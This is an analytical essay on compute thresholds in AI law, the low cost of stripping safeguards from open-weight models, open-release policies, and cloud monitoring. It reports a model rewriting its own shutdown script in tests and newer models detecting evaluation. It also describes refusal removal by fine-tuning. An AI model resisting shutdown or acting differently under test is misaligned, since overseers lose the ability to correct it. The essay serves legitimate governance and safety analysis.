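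SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 x 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have had a developer's duties for the result. That much computing costs $63 million at the reference rate, over 600 times the top budget, so even this bill would have left individuals alone. A federal reporting rule also started at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. (US export controls set thresholds too, but for the performance of chips.)

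### Training a new model

At the reference rate, a person with $99,000 can train a model from random weights with about 4.7 x 10^22 FLOP, a little under half of the EU's lower threshold. At $1.50 per GPU-hour and 60 percent utilisation, the same money buys 1.4 x 10^23 FLOP, so a skilled person with cheap chips could exceed the threshold.

Few people would reach the threshold in practice, because much of a project's spending on computing doesn't count toward it. For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the computing that directly contributes to changes in the model's weights, which excludes evaluations and experiments whose results the developer throws away. If half of the $99,000 goes on these, about 2.3 x 10^22 FLOP count toward the threshold at the reference rate.

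Operations also count the same at any numerical precision, and an H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so in theory using 8 bits could nearly double the total, to just under 10^23. But 8-bit arithmetic shortened nanochat's training by only 4 percent, so the real effect would probably be small.

A private person can be a provider under the Act, but only by placing a model on the EU market under their own name. Someone who trains a model and keeps it on their own computer has none of these duties. Uploading it to a public repository normally counts as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The Act also requires the supply to be "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is hard to say in general when a hobbyist's upload meets that condition.

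The EU's draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines raised it tenfold, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Training with 10^22 FLOP costs about $21,000, so someone with $30,000 could have passed the draft threshold with a single run. TinyLlama and DCLM-1B are both above the draft threshold and below the final one. The European Commission explains that its original examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from universities and non-profits, which had trained them only for research. It decided that these were not typical of the models the Act was meant for. So the gap between an individual's budget and the threshold is at least partly deliberate.

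### Changing someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For full fine-tuning, the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token gives:

6 x weights x new tokens > ⅓ x 6 x weights x original tokens

The number of weights is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the person has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the size of the model. With LoRA, which takes about 4 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6, it would be more than half as many. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, under a fixed one, someone modifying a large model would have become a provider after training on fewer tokens than someone modifying a small one.

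Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, so someone would have to train it on another 12 trillion, a third as many, to become a provider. That would cost $1.2 million.

The rule substitutes a third of the relevant threshold only when the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. The table shows what the rule means for several models. Those with 600 million and 1.5 billion weights come from the Commission's list of examples, which doesn't name them.

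| Original model | Its training compute | Modifier becomes a provider above | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary general-purpose model, compute unknown | – | 3.3 x 10^22 FLOP | $70,000 |
| 600 million weights, 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 x 10^23 | 4.3 x 10^22 | $91,000 |
| 1.5 billion weights, 18 trillion tokens | 1.7 x 10^23 | 5.5 x 10^22 | $117,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 x 10^24 | 5.8 x 10^23 | $1.2 million |
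| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | – | 3.3 x 10^24 | $7 million |

The first row is also the lowest the line can be for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, since a third of a larger number is larger. At the reference rate, then, nobody becomes a provider this way for less than about $70,000. (At the best combination of price and utilisation, it would be about $23,000.)

The top budget covers the first two rows. In the first, a person who continued the pretraining of an 8-billion-weight model would reach the threshold after about 690 billion tokens. The lawyer with 10 billion tokens of court judgments would have to train on them 69 times, but someone adapting a model to a widely spoken language might have enough web text to reach it in one pass. The second row would require training a tiny model on 12 trillion tokens, which makes little sense when better models are free.

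A person who crosses the line with an ordinary model has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and the summary have to cover only the new training data. With a systemic-risk model, the person takes on the full set of duties, including notification. The draft guidelines had put the line at around 3 x 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. That much computing costs roughly $7,000, which is within even the smallest budget.

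Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than any of these thresholds. The $500 that researchers reportedly spent removing Kimi K2.5's safeguards buys about 2.4 x 10^20 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the lowest figure in the table. The gap is probably wider for the strongest downloadable models. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so its training passed 10^25 FLOP if it used more than 16 trillion tokens, which is less than half the number used to train Qwen3-8B. In that case, a person could spend millions of dollars modifying Kimi K3 before the one-third rule applied.

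Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone becomes a new provider if their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third compute figure is an indicator of such a change. A lawyer could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a systemic-risk model changes its systemic risk, however little compute that took. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

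California and New York count all of a model's training toward their compute thresholds and have no separate rule for modifiers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) quotes the New York law as including "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same count in California. Cooley points out that later training could therefore push a model over the threshold when its first training run didn't. An individual could hardly do this, because $99,000 of computing adds only about 0.05 percent of the threshold of 10^26 operations.

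Under this way of counting, someone could spend $2 fine-tuning an open-weight model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The new version would be over the threshold, although the fine-tuner contributed almost none of the compute. Both laws apply to the person who trained the frontier model. This most naturally means whoever supplied that much compute, so the fine-tuner would probably have no duties. This situation may not come up for a while. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than four times as many as Qwen3-8B had.

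### The case against thresholds

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that rules based on compute have a blind spot. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and worries that restricting open-weight models would leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign companies. Set out in steps, the argument about thresholds is:

1. Someone can make a model more dangerous by modifying it after its release.
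2. The most dangerous modifications take very little compute.
3. Thresholds apply only above a certain amount of compute.
4. So the thresholds don't apply to the most dangerous modifications.

The conclusion follows, and the prices in the earlier sections support it. As evidence, Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and less than $0.20 spent on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. That model was closed, so keeping weights private doesn't solve the problem if the company also sells fine-tuning.

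The first step needs a qualification, because removing refusals only exposes abilities the model already had, and adding a new ability is much harder. Most of the danger in a modified model therefore comes from the original training run, which a threshold can cover.

Even an expensive modification may use little training compute. An attacker who wants to restore a model's missing knowledge of biology may need tens of thousands of dollars' worth of data and expert help, none of which counts as training compute. Someone who spent $90,000 on experts and $500 on chips would be as far from the threshold as someone who spent only the $500 on chips.

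On the third step, compute doesn't decide everything in the EU, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. But it would have to know about the model, and it seems very unlikely to designate one of the thousands of modified versions that private individuals have already uploaded.

So the thresholds miss the person who modifies a model. They may still reduce the risk if the original developer has to plan for such people. The European Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so large a modification would change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider is expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones. On that reading, a company that releases the weights of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to assess what the model could do after someone spends $500 on removing its refusals. That would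 answer Gomes, but only for models above the threshold. Qwen3-8B, for instance, was trained with about a sixth of that compute.

### Whether compute measures risk at all

Sara Hooker made a broader objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for what people do with a model after training.

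Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, identify four ways to get a highly capable model without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. The last needs no additional training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered at once might take only 10^24 if it could reason for longer or try many times. Models can in fact solve many more problems in hundreds of attempts than in one. An individual who spends $99,000 on Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers gets about 4 billion tokens of output, and none of the compute used to produce them counts towards a threshold.

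Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, is another gap. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, including data the developer discarded. It doesn't count publicly available synthetic data or the compute that trained the teacher, even if the teacher took a hundred times as much compute to train as the student. Cooley reports that the amended version of New York's law dropped a separate provision for distilled models and a threshold based on cost in dollars.

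Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited role for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what the developer has to do. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it costs almost nothing to measure, and it tends to rise with capability. A compute threshold also exempts everyone who could not afford to train a frontier model.

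This is a good reply to Hooker, since a filter can be inaccurate as long as something better follows it. But it doesn't address Gomes's point, because it treats leaving individuals out as an advantage. Ansari similarly finds thresholds useful for screening models but not enough without rules for what happens after training. There seems to be little disagreement about individuals, and the current dispute is over whether the filter still picks out the right companies.

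*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that compute-threshold regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them. A company with hundreds of employees would find it hard to hide a 10^25 FLOP run for long. But if one person crossed the threshold for modifiers with a $75,000 run, the Commission would probably learn of it only if that person reported it.

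### Strong models that need less compute

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability level that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 1.7 x 10^25 in a year and 2.8 x 10^24 in two. A fixed compute threshold would apply to fewer and fewer of the models at that level.

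In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. A company that trained only efficient models might never qualify, even if its models were as capable as its competitors'.

Growth in training compute, by contrast, brings more models above a fixed threshold each year, including some that are no longer remarkable. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute of frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the EU's systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 for this reason, but that would also exempt more of the models that reach the same capability with less compute. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, and Ansari still listed 10^25 as the figure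 in force in September.

The table shows how long it would take before an individual with $99,000 could train a model as capable as one trained today with each amount of compute. The second column uses Ho and colleagues' estimate. The third uses the 2.5-fold yearly fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, which reflects both cheaper computing and better methods.

| Trained today with | Sixfold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
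|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 5 months | 10 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 years | 6 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 years | 8 years |

These are extrapolations, and the two columns differ by a factor of two. Some of the gains at the leading companies come from methods they don't publish, and others may not work in small runs. But even if the sixfold rate held and an individual could train the equal of today's 10^25 FLOP model in 2029, the run would still use only about 4.7 x 10^22 FLOP at current chip prices, which is below every legal threshold for new models. Most people wouldn't wait until then, because an open-weight model of the same quality would probably be available to download much sooner.

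### Rules that don't count compute

A capability test directly measures what a model can do, which training compute only roughly indicates. The EU already defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, which it presumes are high enough if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has also said that it may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose. But tests come after training, when the developer has already spent the money, and serious tests for biology or cyberattacks need experts.

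Testing every modified model is also impractical. By 2025 the Hugging Face site hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes. Even at $100 each, testing them all would cost more than $200 million and would miss the models that people never upload. It is more practical to test the few strongest original models with their refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The original developer then does the testing, which still covers what an individual could do with the model.

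Duties based on a developer's size are the easiest to administer, because a company's revenue is in its accounts. A size test suits rules that require safety staff and long reports. But the $500 million revenue line in California and New York excludes individuals even more completely than the compute threshold does, and a developer's lack of money doesn't make a modified model safer. The line also gives lighter duties to a well-funded start-up with few customers. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who would start with duties on the original developers and voluntary guidance for people who modify models, and would regulate those people directly only later. That order seems sensible for the $2 fine-tuning runs that make up most of what individuals do.

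Rules on use can apply to a person at any budget. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains that duties pass to someone who modifies a high-risk AI system, and a system is high-risk because of what people use it for. A consultant could spend $2 on fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to rank job applicants and sell the result to employers. The fine-tuning would use about two millionths of the compute at which the one-third rule applies. But Mayer Brown lists tools that rank and filter candidates as an example of a high-risk use when employers rely mainly on the scores. The consultant would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, a date postponed by this year's amendments.

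The same amendments ban AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers anyone who puts a system on the EU market for this purpose, or without reasonable measures to prevent it, and anyone who uses one to make such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A person can fine-tune an image model to make these images for a few dollars, and no compute threshold would have applied to them.

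These rules work best against people who sell or publish something, because the authorities can see what they release. Someone who removes a model's refusals at home to plan a cyberattack is already breaking the law, or soon will be, and is unlikely to care about another rule. Gomes similarly argues that liability gives companies a reason to be careful but does little about misuse by people with no business to lose.

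## What cheap modification means for releasing model weights

Since compute thresholds miss the person who modifies a model, much depends on an earlier decision, the developer's choice to publish the weights. The usual argument for caution runs:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards cheaply.
3. So a developer should judge a release as if the model had no safeguards.

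This argument is about how to judge a release. It doesn't show that releasing is wrong, because a model without safeguards may still be harmless or no more dangerous than models people can already download.

### How well the argument holds

The claim that released weights cannot be recalled is hard to dispute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), by researchers at a Brussels think tank, points out that people can copy and pass on published weights indefinitely. Hugging Face can delete its own copy of a model but not the copies on private computers. Licences do little to help. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Withdrawal might have some effect on the very largest models. Few people can afford the 32 chips that Kimi K3 needs, so most users depend on a hosting company, which could stop offering it.

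The claim about safeguards is nearly as strong, since a user can remove a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars and external filters don't come with the weights. Keeping certain knowledge out of the training data may be the exception, but researchers disagree about how well that safeguard lasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards.

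*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the model developer's. Someone with a five-figure budget roughly fits the second category, but they may not need to modify the model themselves, because anyone can download a version from which a professional team has already removed the safeguards. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-funded group willing to share its work.

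Assuming that a released model has no safeguards is slightly too pessimistic, because refusals still stop people who ask on impulse and protect companies that build on the model carelessly. The assumption can also be too optimistic, because further training may add ability. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and then made GLM-5.3 from the same base model. The new model's description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains to training after pretraining and reports that the model's ability in cyberattacks grew faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws.

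Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would not have revealed most of that ability. OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss had added little cybersecurity ability, so the amount that extra training can add seems to vary a lot between models, or to have grown since 2025. An individual probably couldn't pay for training on Z.ai's scale, but another company could.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

If the argument is right, a developer should test a model as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, without filters or refusals and after extra training that a plausible attacker could afford.

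A provider's filters alone can change the result of a safety test. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them. Testing only the hosted version would have shown less than a third of the unfiltered rate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, leaves out loss of control over AI systems because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The shutdown result is some evidence that it does, though from one model.

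*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small before releasing them in 2026. The company fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and ran them on tests of weapons knowledge and cyberattacks. These versions scored about the same as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling and found no ability that would add meaningfully to the risk from models already available.

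Tests like these can be cheap to run. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one attempt at a simulated network attack, using up to 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2. Ten attempts and $500 to remove the refusals come to less than $1,000, so an outside researcher with $10,000 could test ten models. Building the simulated network, or watching people work in a real laboratory, costs more. Results can also be misleading, because newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

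### Marginal risk

A dangerous ability doesn't settle whether a release makes the world more dangerous. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose 1,000 people want to break into company networks, and 20 of them would succeed with existing tools. A new open-weight model would raise that to 50, so its release adds 30 break-ins. Now suppose another company has already published a comparable model, with which 48 would succeed. Releasing the same new model, with the same safeguards, then adds only two break-ins because the other model came out first.

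OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can modify, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which people could already download, did about as well.

The weakness of this reasoning is that small additions accumulate. If 15 developers in turn each release a model that adds two break-ins, every release passes the test, but together they add 30 break-ins, as many as the single release that looked serious. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend. A developer could also compare each new model with what was available a year or two earlier.

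A smaller model can add risk even if an equally capable larger one is already public, because it costs less to run. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. With each weight stored in 8 bits, it fits on one machine with eight H100s, which costs $24 an hour at the reference rate. $10,000 pays for 17 days of running it, compared with four days for Kimi K3.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

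Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards building a working attack from each of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The other is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The table also includes the leading American models' ExploitBench average, from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

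| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The evidence is thin, because their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms on the undefended network.

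Since Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack, an attacker wouldn't even need to pay for removing them.

Kimi K3 looks weak against the best American models, which the institutes tested with external safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker without special access would compare Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model for cyberattacks in June. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 8 points and six steps. Six more gains of 8 points would take open-weight models past the American average of 76.2 percent, even though each gain would look modest compared with the one before.

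### How far open models lag behind

The UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) found a similar lag for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. The model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December in overall ability, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February in cyberattacks.

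Later estimates vary by ability. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. In their July report on research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate three to twelve months, depending on the ability.

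The lag gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find a new class of software flaw today, a downloadable model may be able to do the same by next summer, and no one would be able to monitor its use or close an attacker's account. But the lag may not stay the same. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, and the UK institute doesn't treat its figures as a forecast of how soon open-weight models will match them.

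### Releasing in stages, or not at all

A developer can extend that time by opening access gradually. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a Concordia AI researcher believed this was the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights. Z.ai also listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. A project can fix an urgent flaw in two weeks, but many organisations take longer than that to install the fix.

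Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in more stages. A small group first uses the model through the company's servers, then the public does, and vetted defenders and researchers get deeper access. Customers can also fine-tune a hosted copy. The company can monitor and reverse each of these steps, and may decide never to publish the weights. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it would profit from this arrangement. Hosted fine-tuning isn't safe by itself, as the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed.

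Withholding the weights altogether works only while nobody else publishes an equally capable model. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private, people could have downloaded GLM-5.3 about a month later. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is probably at least as good at cyberattacks. So withholding would have given defenders about one more month. Defenders would gain much more time if the withheld model were far ahead of every open rival, and releasing such a model would also add the most risk.

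A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, which is a reason to wait when test results are unclear. Waiting leaves the option to publish later, but it also delays everyone who would have used the model well.

### Release policies since 2024

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report judged open weights by their marginal risk and concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting them, but it didn't rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence and prepare to act. The models available then were much weaker than Kimi K3.

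Tse and colleagues summarise the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. The safety report itself also says that releasing one model creates a risk for others, because attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has modified it. For a yellow-zone model, the developer limits access or releases it in stages. A red-zone model has crossed a line the developer set in advance, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and the developer stops its release. Tse and colleagues argue that the limits should be stricter for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities, but they don't give numbers. Z.ai,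 whose staff helped write the framework, publishes open-weight models.

DeepSeek published a more specific policy on 3 December 2026. Under the policy, DeepSeek rates a model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also tests each candidate for open release without external filters.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
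|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Normal procedures |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Analysis that shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

L1 depends entirely on marginal risk, so the limit rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model. The red lines at L2 and L3 partly correct for this because they don't change when competitors release new models. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and ChinaTechNews notes that it doesn't promise to publish its full analyses. The committee members come from the company's own teams, including management and product staff, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The same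 article reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies.

American companies disagree about what the law should require. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, the company opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where an attack might take far less time than developing and distributing a vaccine.

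Each side has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to those who run open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, worry that strict rules would protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Exempting less capable models from the tests, which Anthropic supports, would address part of that concern.

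### Whether access turns into harm

A model can score well on a test without helping anyone carry out an attack. The best direct evidence in biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. The trial therefore measures marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI models add to what people could already do with the internet.

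Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

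The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because only nine people finished the core tasks and the range includes more than a doubling. It also didn't test trained biologists, who might make better use of the same advice. Its main limitation is that it didn't test later models. With a lag of three to twelve months, the best downloadable models of December 2026 are probably more capable than the closed models available during the trial. A new trial would take months, and newer models would be out by the time it ended.

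Outside biology, some harm has clearly happened. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that open-weight models play a part in many incidents of misuse, and list cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent among the fastest-growing kinds. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. These cases don't show how many of the attacks would have failed without open models.

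Defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, closed American models refused to help investigate because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

### The case for open weights

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers learned how shallow refusals are by fine-tuning open models and examining their internals. Research on filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data also depends on models that outsiders can attack. A company could privately give selected researchers this access, but it would then control who could scrutinize its models.

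Open-weight models have practical advantages in privacy and price. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' notes to another company, and the model won't change or disappear when a provider updates its service. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the low price helps attackers as much as anyone else.

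Open weights also spread power. According to a count cited by Gomes, only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. Countries without them can't train a leading model, but people there can download one and adapt it to their own language and laws. Once they have it, no foreign supplier can raise the price or cut off access.

Gomes also claims that restrictions push users towards less careful suppliers. His evidence includes a smuggling network that moved Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million, and a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but neither involves open-weight models or shows that restrictions increased total harm.

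Gomes's objection is most convincing when only some suppliers face the restriction. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and argues that the US should develop safer ones. If American companies alone stopped publishing weights, ordinary users would probably switch to Chinese models. Someone planning an attack would look for the model with the weakest safeguards in any case. If the leading developers in both countries held back their most dangerous models, there would be no equally capable model to switch to, and the objection would be much weaker.

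### Stating a safeguard's strength in dollars

A developer who publishes weights could state how much computing and skilled work it takes to undo the safeguards. None of the policies above requires this, but a careful developer already runs most of the tests needed to work it out. For Kimi K2.5, it would be about $500 of computing and ten hours of skilled work.

For a model with stronger safeguards, the statement might be that six methods of attack, each with $30,000 of computing and $40,000 of expert data, restored no more than a tenth of the missing ability. A useful figure would list computing, data and labour separately, because their prices change at different rates. It would give the computing in FLOP as well as dollars, with the date and the price per GPU-hour. It would also distinguish the cost of the cheapest successful attack from the amount at which the developer stopped testing.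 The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood $26 of training, which is the amount at which testing stopped. The later challenge to that result shows why outsiders need to repeat such tests.

A developer could overstate the cost of undoing its safeguard by choosing weak attacks to test it with. To discourage this, a company that claims the cost is at least $30,000 could offer that sum as a prize to anyone who undoes the safeguard for less. The safeguard in the contest would cover a harmless subject instead of the dangerous one.

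Someone with the smallest budget considered here can afford to remove any safeguard that costs less than $10,000 to undo, so such safeguards should count for little in a decision to release a dangerous model. The value of a safeguard that costs more to undo depends on the cost of unlocking the nearest substitute, because an attacker can switch models.

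## What monitoring of rented chips can and cannot see

A developer can't monitor what people do with downloaded weights. But someone who modifies a large model usually has to rent chips, and the rental company has records of the payment and the hours used. Several proposals would have these companies help enforce rules on AI. This could work for very large training runs, but it is much harder for five-figure projects because a harmful job and a harmless one can look identical from outside.

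### What a provider already knows

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read cloud companies' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what these companies record about their customers. The table applies the findings to a person who fine-tunes a model on a rented machine.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals about the job |
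|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, address, card details, times of access | Yes, though some of it may be false | Who is probably responsible |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and a customer can hardly alter it | The most computing the job can have used |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Probably the kind of work |
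| Measurements of each chip | Share of its processor and memory speed in use | At some providers | The kind of work, more reliably |
| Contents | Code, training data, settings | Normally not | What the model is learning |

On a marketplace, one company takes the payment and a stranger owns the machine, so neither has the whole record.

The bill is enough to rule out a frontier training run. At full 16-bit speed, which no real job reaches, an H100 does about 3.6 x 10^18 FLOP an hour. The 3,300 GPU-hours that $10,000 buys therefore can't exceed 1.2 x 10^22 FLOP, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. It gives only an upper limit, because the bill doesn't show how the customer used the hours. The customer may have spent them on one small pretraining run, a hundred fine-tuning runs, an app that answers users' questions, or a weather simulation.

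A cloud provider also cannot tell from the bill whether fine-tuning is harmful. Researchers reportedly spent $500 removing Kimi K2.5's refusals, enough to rent an eight-chip machine for about 21 hours at the reference rate. A company could easily spend as much fine-tuning a model on its old customer emails.

### What the hardware shows

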